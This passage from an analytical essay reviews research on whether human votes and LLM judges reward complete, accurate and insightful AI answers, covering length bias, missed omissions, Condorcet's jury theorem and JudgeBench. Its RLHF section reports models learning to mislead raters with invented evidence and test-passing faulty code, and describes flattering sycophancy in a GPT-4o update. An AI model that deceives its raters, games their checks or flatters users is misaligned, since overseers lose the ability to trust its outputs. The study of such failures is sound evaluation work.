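A voter who doubts the claim about salt substitutes can look it up, but they can notice that a warning about potassium is missing only if they already know it belongs there. Someone who knew that would have had less need to ask the question.

People also don't seem to suspect that something is missing. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports an experiment that tested this with 1,261 Americans. Participants read about a school that was running out of water and recommended whether it should merge with another school. Some read three arguments for merging and three against, while others read only the three arguments on one side. People who read one side rated the adequacy of their information and their own competence to decide just as highly as people who read both. They were also slightly more confident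 in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Yet their recommendations depended heavily on which side they had read. About 88% of those who read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read both sides and about 23% of those who read only the arguments against.

The participants in that experiment were not rating a chatbot. Unlike them, a voter on Arena has a second answer to compare with the first. If answer B warns about potassium and answer A does not, the voter can see the difference. When some of Gehlbach and colleagues' participants later read the arguments they had missed, their confidence fell, but most kept their original recommendation.

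Comparing two answers can't reveal a point that both omit, and a voter without expertise may not know whether an extra point in one of them is necessary or padding. In an example from *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), an expert compared two explanations of why people go bald on top of the head. The expert preferred the answer that gave two causes to the one that gave a single theory, but noted that both had left out a third major cause, genetics. A rater without expertise could have counted the causes in each answer, but would have needed some knowledge of baldness to notice that genetics was missing.

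Omissions can be hard to spot even for a judge that has all the relevant facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations. The notes came in pairs that were identical except that one had a fact removed, added or altered, and the judges had the full transcript to check against. On a scale where guessing scores 0.50, eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the sound note from the flawed one when a fact was added or altered, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was removed.

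Fox and colleagues suggest that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to check. They got better results by having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. With the best version of this method, the judge flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. The best of the original judges had flagged 8% of the notes with omissions at a similar false-alarm rate, but the new method still missed most of them.

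Doctors may not have the same blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. But *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, concludes that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify. Unlike most voters on a medical question, these reviewers had the training to know what belonged in the text.

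### Length as a substitute for breadth

A rater who can't judge whether an answer covers the necessary points can still see how long it is. Length is a reasonable clue, since a two-sentence answer can't cover 20 points, and raters appear to use it. In the votes on web-searching chatbots that Miroyan and colleagues analysed, a one-unit advantage in scaled length corresponded to winning about 58% of the votes between equally good models, but only about 54% on questions that asked for a fact, evidently because voters wanted less length when there was less to cover.

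LLM judges show a similar pattern. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer of two news summaries about 74% of the time, although the winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the losers. For medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that each doubling of length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher.

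None of these figures separates length from content, and style control cannot fully separate them either. The longer answers may have won because they contained more of what the reader needed.

Longer responses also tend to contain more errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia and Google results. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography contains five times as many claims and almost nine times as many false ones.

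Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause. They planted a false date in the first sentence of a biography to test whether one mistake would lead to others, but the rest of the text was no less accurate. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. They conclude that the model begins with the facts it knows best and gradually runs out of reliable ones. Newer models will have different error rates, but this pattern would be a problem for any rater who treats length as a sign of quality, because the later, less reliable claims look just like the earlier ones.

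### Long and wrong against short and right

*Style Over Substance*, by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji, is the most direct test of how raters weigh length against truth. The study compared answers with deliberate flaws. It used 40 questions that the general public could understand, such as how to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, programming and creative writing. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three contained factual errors of increasing number or severity, one had spelling mistakes and one had bad grammar. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited any that lacked the intended flaws.

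The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji then collected pairwise comparisons from 377 American crowdworkers with excellent records on earlier tasks, who had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. They also recruited 20 people they called experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. These people were well-educated generalists rather than specialists in the subjects of the questions. Each kind of answer has its own Elo rating below, as if it were a separate model.

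| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Bad grammar but no factual errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, 1025 to 970, which corresponds to preferring the long answer about 58% of the time. The graduates rated the short correct answers higher, 1029 to 892, which corresponds to preferring them about 69% of the time.

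The two groups differed much more about errors than about length. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points among the crowdworkers and 133 among the graduates. Adding major errors to a long answer lowered its score by 66 points among the crowdworkers and 270 among the graduates. When both answers were long, the crowdworkers still preferred the correct one, but they gave correctness about half as much weight as length.

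The graduates' figures are less certain because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Each kind of answer appeared in about 33 of those, so its rating could easily be off by 50 points. The 270-point penalty for major errors is too large to be explained by an error of that size, but the reversal between long wrong answers and short correct ones is less certain. It is also unclear how much of the preference for longer answers was a mistake. Cutting an answer in half also removes content, and raters may have preferred the longer answers for that content.

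Even when Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, crowdworkers gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 955. With that difference, crowdworkers would be expected to choose the correct answer over the flawed one 51 times in 100.

A rater who notices an error may still prefer the answer that contains it. GPT-4, as a judge, gave long answers with several minor errors a higher overall rating than short correct ones (1206 against 1096). Its written explanations sometimes identified the factual errors in an answer that it still chose over a shorter correct one.

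### What experts and crowdworkers give as reasons

Ratings show which answer people chose but not why. To learn why, Xu and colleagues hired people with degrees and work experience in seven fields, including biology, law and economics. These experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project in which crowdworkers judged answers with the help of source documents.

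The experts mentioned factuality in 36 of their explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was the deciding reason in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. In both groups, the most common deciding reason was how easy the answer was to understand.

This comparison partly favours the experts, whose explanations were about three times as long and so had more room to mention factuality. The two groups also judged different questions and answers. The difference in completeness is based on a few explanations and could be due to chance. Still, its direction makes sense, since judging whether an answer is complete requires knowing what it should contain.

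The crowdworkers' other reasons complicate the idea that generalists simply like long answers. They were far more likely than the experts to say that conciseness had decided their choice, and they preferred short, direct answers even when these might have been incomplete. Perhaps the source documents made them rely less on length, or perhaps people praise conciseness when they explain a choice but are impressed by length when they make one. Both groups of crowdworkers relied on features they could see without knowing the subject, and such features can count for an answer in one setting and against it in another.

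A much larger analysis suggests that ordinary raters value completeness, defined as whether an answer addresses everything the question asks. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, gathered 1.3 million preferences between long answers and fitted a regression to about 5,000 of them. Completeness had a weight of 0.41, second only to coherence at 0.59, while factuality had a weight of 0.05. A reader can judge this kind of completeness by comparing the answer with the question. If someone asks about side effects and dosage, anyone can see that an answer leaves out dosage, but recognizing that it should also mention potassium requires knowledge that the question doesn't supply.

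The low weight for factuality needs some caution too. Automatic tools supplied all the quality scores, so noise may have lowered the weight, as it may have in Hosking and colleagues' regression. Most of the preferences also came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange rather than people comparing chatbots.

### Scoring answers against a list

If raters can't see what is missing, researchers can list what should be there before anyone looks at the answers. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, automate this. Their program retrieves documents about a question, extracts individual facts from them and removes duplicates. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its importance to the topic, and the program combines these into a weight. Weighted recall is then

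weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all the facts

The weights can change which answer looks broader. Suppose 5 of the pharmacist's 20 points are vital and have a weight of 1, while the other 15 weigh 0.2 each, for a total weight of 8. If A covers all five vital points and five minor ones, its weighted recall is 6/8, or 0.75. If B covers two vital points and fourteen minor ones, its recall is only 4.8/8, or 0.60, even though it covers six more points than A.

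Jafari and colleagues found that making more claims was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score. On 200 questions that called for long factual answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made 5.2. Gemini's recall was only slightly higher (44.4% versus 42.6%), and its precision was much lower (28.6% versus 38.6%). These are small, older models, and the precision figures are low partly because the program counts even a true claim as unsupported if the retrieved documents don't mention it. The comparison between the two models is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

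Specialists can make a better list than a program can, but it takes much more work. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 cases based on real requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models suggested what a doctor might do in each case, and physicians reduced the suggestions to 4,249 possible actions. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action on a nine-point scale from harmful to necessary. An AI system lost precision by recommending a harmful action and recall by leaving out a necessary one, with larger penalties for more dangerous mistakes.

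Nearly all the systems had worse recall than precision, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A rater who checked only the claims an answer made would have missed most of these errors. That share may be somewhat inflated, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. The list may also lack necessary actions that none of the eight models suggested.

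Omissions are not always the more common failure, however. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) counted errors and omissions separately at each stage of treatment. During the initial work-up, models left out 33.4% of the necessary decisions and got only 0.3% wrong. During staging, which determines how far a cancer has spread, they left out 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. A rater who checked only for errors, or only for omissions, would therefore have overrated the models at one of these two stages.

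Any measure of recall also depends on who draws up the list. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two board-certified clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a program had found in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. Disagreement this large could easily change the result of the lisinopril example. If a second pharmacist removed five points that only B had covered, A's F1 would rise to 0.80 and B's would fall to 0.77.

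## Accuracy: when raters can detect an error and when more raters help

Raters might judge accuracy better than they judge breadth, since a false claim is there on the page for anyone to check. A crowd can also reach the right verdict when many of its members are wrong. The argument that votes track truth combines these ideas and rests on four premises:

1. Raters can tell a true answer from a false one more often than chance.
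2. They read the answers closely enough to use that ability.
3. When they recognize that an answer is false, they vote against it.
4. Their remaining mistakes are independent, so the mistakes cancel out over many votes.

If raters are able to detect an error, do the reading needed to find it, and vote according to what they find, each vote is more likely than not to be correct. If their mistakes are also independent, the majority of a large group will almost always be right. Each of these conditions holds for only some questions.

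### Whether raters can tell true from false

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) tests this ability with difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

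Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. If a person either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of 34% means they know about 12% of the answers. The same person would choose correctly between the right answer and one wrong one about 56% of the time (12% plus half of 88%). The same calculation gives the specialists about 77%. These are rough conversions, because people can often rule out an option without knowing the answer. *GPQA* is also close to a worst case, since Rein and colleagues paid bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong. Still, 56% after half an hour of searching is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and few voters search that long.

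Patients' questions are usually easier than that, but laypeople may not be much better at judging the answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public's questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions, each with one answer, without knowing who had written it. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers.

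So they trusted accurate answers slightly more than inaccurate ones. If one of these people had to choose between an accurate and an inaccurate AI answer, and picked at random when both seemed valid or both seemed invalid, they would choose the accurate one about 54% of the time. They also found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' (4.58 out of 5 for accurate AI answers and 4.48 for inaccurate ones, against 3.97 for the doctors'), so clarity may have mattered more to them than accuracy.

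These figures are less alarming than they look because of how the physicians labeled the answers. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes", so some of these answers contained nothing that a physician had called wrong. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues showed AI and doctors' answers to six other physicians without naming the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Today's models make far fewer medical errors than GPT-3, but that doesn't make readers better at noticing the errors that remain.

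Programmers have an advantage over patients because they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 12 programmers, nearly all students, pairs of answers to real programming questions. One answer came from the free version of ChatGPT and the other was the accepted answer from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. The participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They could search the web and test the code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

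They spotted 61% of the wrong answers. They also rated the human answers as more correct on average (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5) and preferred them 65% of the time, so they could evidently tell the difference. The 61% alone wouldn't show this, because someone who called every answer wrong would spot 100%.

The cases where the programmers preferred ChatGPT are less reassuring. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the study's eight questions (63%). If errors had put the programmers off, fewer than 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong, but 77% were. With so few people and questions, the increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the expected decrease. When Kabir and colleagues asked participants about the errors they had missed, seven said the answer's logical, readable explanation had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise.

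These results suggest that the premise about ability is usually true, but often only barely. Laypeople do a little better than chance on medical answers, and programmers with time and tools do considerably better on code.

### How much raters read

Most raters get less time than those programmers and have less reason to use it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what 300 crowdworkers read while choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers. The screen blurred all text except the words under the cursor, so the cursor's path showed roughly which words a person had read and for how long. Each crowdworker earned $3 for completing a tutorial and judging ten pairs. The answers averaged about 140 words, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

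Raters rarely skipped the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on, particularly in the answer they ended up rejecting. De Langis and colleagues infer that raters often decide partway through reading. Raters reread some of the text in 54% of cases. They reread the answer they went on to choose 38% of the time and the one they rejected 25% of the time, apparently to confirm a decision rather than to test it.

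This is a poor way to look for errors if later claims in a long answer tend to be less reliable, as Zhao and colleagues' work on biographies suggests.

Nobody in the mouse-tracking experiment checked whether the answers were true, so it doesn't show how many errors skipping caused. Some skipping is sensible, because a rater who sees in the first sentence that an answer is about the wrong drug doesn't need to finish it. Revealing text with a mouse is also slow, which may have made people skip more than they normally would. Agreement among the raters was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25), but those who skipped more did not disagree more.

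Better conditions can make raters check answers more carefully. All of Kabir and colleagues' participants copied code from at least one answer and tested it. An employer can give raters time, tools and a reason to find errors, whereas a leaderboard that relies on unpaid visitors depends on how much attention they choose to give.

### Whether a known error decides the vote

A rater who has found an error may still vote for the answer that contains it, and this is sometimes reasonable. If one answer gets a drug's release date wrong but includes a vital warning that the other omits, a patient should prefer the first. The premise therefore needs to apply only to errors that matter.

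People say such errors matter to them. Ten of the 12 programmers named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. Hosking and colleagues' regression could not test this because it did not identify which errors raters noticed.

Faulty citations are a cleaner test because readers can spot some of the faults without knowing the subject. Miroyan and colleagues' voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. By contrast, *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on a similar site, where researchers compare answers based on scientific papers, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. These voters also favored longer answers less strongly, with a coefficient of 0.14 against 0.33 for Miroyan and colleagues' voters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds, on another set of research questions, that human judges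 were less likely to choose an answer whose in-text citations did not match its reference list. Such a mismatch can be a sign that the model invented a source.

These voters apparently penalized faults they could see. The contrast between the two sites suggests that when votes don't match factual accuracy, the main reason is more likely that people miss errors than that they notice and forgive them. It doesn't prove that researchers are more careful, because the sites differ in their questions as well as their voters.

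### Votes from people with no opinion

A rater who can't tell which answer is true usually has to vote anyway. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They call such answers non-attitudes. People give them when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

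Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes in two existing sets of ratings. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings.) In one set, they found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 20% of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100, presumably because a greeting offers so little to judge.

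The other set contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so the inconsistency doesn't seem to be random noise that would cancel out in an average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this could come from the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

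These results concern harm, which is partly a matter of values, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test judgments of accuracy. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But a voter who knows no pharmacology and must choose between two answers about ibuprofen and lisinopril is in a similar position, and which way such voters lean can decide the result.

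Suppose 20% of voters recognize the correct answer about ibuprofen and vote for it. The probability p that a vote goes to the correct answer is then

p = k + (1 − k)g

where k is the share of voters who recognize the correct answer (0.2) and g is the chance that one of the others picks it anyway. If the others choose at random, g is 0.5 and p is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the wrong answer is better written and three-quarters of the others choose it, g is 0.25 and p is only 40%. The voters know just as much about drugs in both cases.

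### What a majority adds

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 why the difference between 60% and 40% matters. If three raters vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, more often than any single rater.

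For 11 raters, a majority means at least six, and the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(11, k) p^k (1 − p)^(11−k), summed over k = 6, 7, ..., 11

where k is now the number of raters who are right and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from 11. With p at 60%, the six terms add up to about 75%. With p at 40%, they add up to only 25%. Condorcet's jury theorem states the general rule. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority approaches certainty of being right as the group grows. If they are each right less than half the time, it approaches certainty of being wrong.

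A majority can choose the better-written answer over the correct one even when the average voter is right more than half the time. Suppose again that 20% of voters know the answer, and that three-quarters of the rest choose whichever answer is better written. If the better-written answer is correct in half of the pairs, the average voter is right 80% of the time on those pairs (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75) and 40% of the time on the others, or 60% overall. The last row of the table shows the majority's results.

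| How often each voter is right | One voter | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every pair | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% on every pair | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 80% on half the pairs, 40% on the other half | 60% | 62% | 51% |

With 101 voters, the majority vote is less accurate than with 11, and less accurate than a single voter. The voters don't consult each other, but they share a preference for better-written answers, so they make mistakes on the same pairs. A large crowd nearly always picks the better-written answer, whether or not it is correct.

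The same arithmetic applies when thousands of Arena visitors compare the same two models on different questions. If model Y is usually wrong but writes better than model X, and each vote has a 40% chance of favouring X, more votes will only shrink the margin of error around Y's rating and make it more certain that Y ranks higher.

A crowd's mistakes cancel out best when its members lean in opposite directions. For some subjects, researchers can arrange this.

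### The best case for lay crowds

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, 2021) asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. They saw only each article's headline and opening, while three professional fact-checkers researched the whole article. The average rating of a small lay crowd, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with each other.

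This is the strongest evidence that people without special training can collectively judge truth, and they did it quickly. The crowd may still have been wrong at times, since even the professionals did not always agree.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) had less success. In *Moderating with the Mob*, they had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers judge 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. None of their methods for combining the lay judgments matched the professionals, and the methods worked best when they used only people with high political knowledge. Because the stories were new, raters had less published information to check them against.

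The wording of the question may also matter. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowdworkers' ratings of political statements with the verdicts of two fact-checking organizations, PolitiFact in the United States and RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia. The workers' ratings of overall truthfulness followed the verdicts more clearly than their ratings of correctness and precision did. The organizations publish only an overall verdict, so this doesn't show that the correctness and precision ratings were wrong, but the workers evidently did not treat "truthful" and "correct" as the same thing.

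A crowd that can judge news may still misjudge expert answers. Most adults know enough about politics and everyday life to find an invented story implausible, but someone who has never heard of the drug lisinopril can't tell whether a claim about it is plausible. False news stories are also often wrong in their main claim, which the headline states, whereas an expert answer may be right except for one dose.

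With news, Democrats and Republicans also tend to believe different false stories, so a politically balanced crowd cancels out much of the bias. This doesn't work for questions about drug interactions, because readers favor fluent, confident answers and no group has the opposite preference. Many chatbot developers have also trained their models on ratings from the kind of crowd that later judges them, whereas the writers of the false news stories had no such ratings to learn from.

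### Replacing votes with known answers

When a question has an answer key, researchers can measure correctness without votes. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges this way, rather than by how often they agreed with people.

The researchers started with hard questions that had known answers, taken from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, then paired right answers with wrong ones to make 350 pairs. Each pair's label records which answer is correct, so it doesn't depend on any rater's taste.

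The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so they are similar in style and a judge can't just learn to favour one model's way of writing. Tan and colleagues also removed answers that the program had marked wrong only because of their format. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and got no credit if its two verdicts contradicted each other.

When simply told to choose the better answer, GPT-4o was right on 51% of the pairs. Telling it to work out its own answer first raised this to 57%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025 that reasons at length before answering, reached 81%. A judge that tossed a coin each time would contradict itself on half the pairs and get only 25% right, so Tan and colleagues are slightly unfair in describing GPT-4o's first score as no better than random guessing. Guessing would give 50% for reward models, because they score each answer separately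 and the order doesn't affect them. Five of them scored between 59% and 64%.

Models usually scored about as well at judging answers as at solving the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 55% of the problems and judged 57% of the pairs correctly. For these models, recognizing a correct answer was not much easier than producing one. If the same is true of people, a rater who can't answer a question will often be unable to judge answers to it. The *GPQA* results suggest something similar.

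Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers would also do badly on such questions and would favour the longer or more plausible answer. They may well be right, but they did not test this by having people judge the pairs. *JudgeBench* also checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

They propose that judges in general should consider first whether an answer addresses the request, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2", which is true but irrelevant, and "Madrid", however badly written, is better than "Barcelona".

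### Training a model on people's approval

Training a model on people's ratings can change which errors it still makes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing.

In one task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

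For the story questions, the researchers trained the models with a reward model based on either Arena votes or people's verdicts about similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how the human raters did before and after this training. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

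| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after the training, although the models were rarely more correct. In the second row, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If 11 such raters voted independently and each had a 41.5% chance of being right on every question, their majority would be right only about 28% of the time.

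The raters tried as hard as before, using their full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the trained model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. In one example, its program passed all the raters' tests but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests but often failed the first test a rater tried.

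### The dispute over Wen and colleagues' result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on part of this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the stories to less than a tenth of their average length during training, and estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could not judge whether an answer was correct. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with Arena votes, the model learned to answer about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

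They then repeated that training with full stories, a newer model and instructions to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement. They tested only one of the three kinds of training this way and did not repeat the experiment with human raters.

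*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers shorten texts in training, and that they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because a reward model trained on the votes of people who never checked the source can't learn what the source says. But their original paper mentioned neither restriction, and few developers would choose to train a model on questions it had no means of answering.

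The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It weakens the evidence about raters much less, since they had the full stories and a possible bonus and still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The result for programs is also less affected. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

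They also accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-known case of sycophancy is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recounts that when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Users rate their own conversations, and they may like an answer because it flatters them. Paid raters judging someone else's question have less reason to reward flattery, so the two sources of feedback may produce different faults.

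*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures subtler faults than false statements. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction score, an increase of 48%. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often made true but misleading statements. A fact-checker who marked each sentence true or false could miss the misleading statements.

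Training on ratings can leave a model with errors that raters are less likely to catch, even if the model never learns to mislead anyone. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which raters catch 60. If training removes exactly those 60, the model becomes much more accurate, but raters will miss all 40 remaining errors. Wen and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A developer who measures raters' accuracy once, on an early model, and relies on that figure would not detect the change.

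## Insight: whether a rating can tell a new and true idea from an impressive one

Researchers can check accuracy against an answer key and breadth against a list of necessary points, but nobody can list insights in advance. The pharmacist who listed 20 points about lisinopril would learn nothing new from an answer that repeated them. So someone has to read the answer and judge whether it contains an insight, and readers can easily mistake an impressive idea for a new and true one.

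### What counts as an insight

An insight is a point that is true, important and new to a well-informed reader. A rater can judge whether a point is true only by checking it or by knowing the subject well enough to see why it holds. Judging its importance requires knowing what would follow from it, such as which treatment a doctor would change or which experiment a scientist would drop. Judging whether it is new requires knowing what people in the field already know. One earlier paper with the same idea is enough to show that the idea isn't new, but a rater who can't think of such a paper may have read too little. A rater who has read too little may also fail to notice what an answer leaves out.

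A claim can be true and important without being an insight. A patient may be delighted to learn that people who take lisinopril should avoid potassium-based salt substitutes, but the warning is already in the textbooks.

In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Most specialists blamed stress and acid, and many thought bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. The idea was an insight even while it sounded wrong to the specialists, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

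The Hygia trial in Spain reported in 2019 that taking blood pressure drugs at bedtime nearly halved heart attacks, strokes and similar events. This would have been a remarkable insight if true. But TIME, a British trial of more than 21,000 patients, found in 2022 that the time of day made no significant difference.

The patient had a sudden feeling of insight about a fact that pharmacists consider routine. Many specialists had no such feeling about the bacterium and remained unconvinced. The claim about bedtime was new, and it was persuasive because it came from a large trial, but it was probably false.

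An answer can be excellent without any insight. The warning about salt is worth more to the patient than most insights would be. Whether something counts as an insight depends on the date and the field. Every medical student now learns about the bacterium, and a point that statisticians find obvious may be new to cardiologists. A developer who asks raters to score "insight" should therefore specify who the point must be new to.

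### Profound sentences and satisfying explanations

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, tested how readily people see depth where there is none. About 280 students rated ten sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which websites had generated by putting random buzzwords into grammatical patterns. On a scale from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"), the average rating was 2.6, and about a quarter of the students gave an average of 3 ("fairly profound") or more.

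A sentence with no meaning can't be true, important or new, so these students were rating something other than insight. Such ratings still carry some information, since participants in a later experiment rated well-known motivational sayings higher than the random sentences. But they rated plain facts lowest, such as that newborn babies need constant attention. Students with better verbal ability found the random sentences less profound. The correlation was −0.37, so verbal ability accounts for about 14% of the variation in ratings. Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies and teaches reasoning, later found a similar pattern with IQ.

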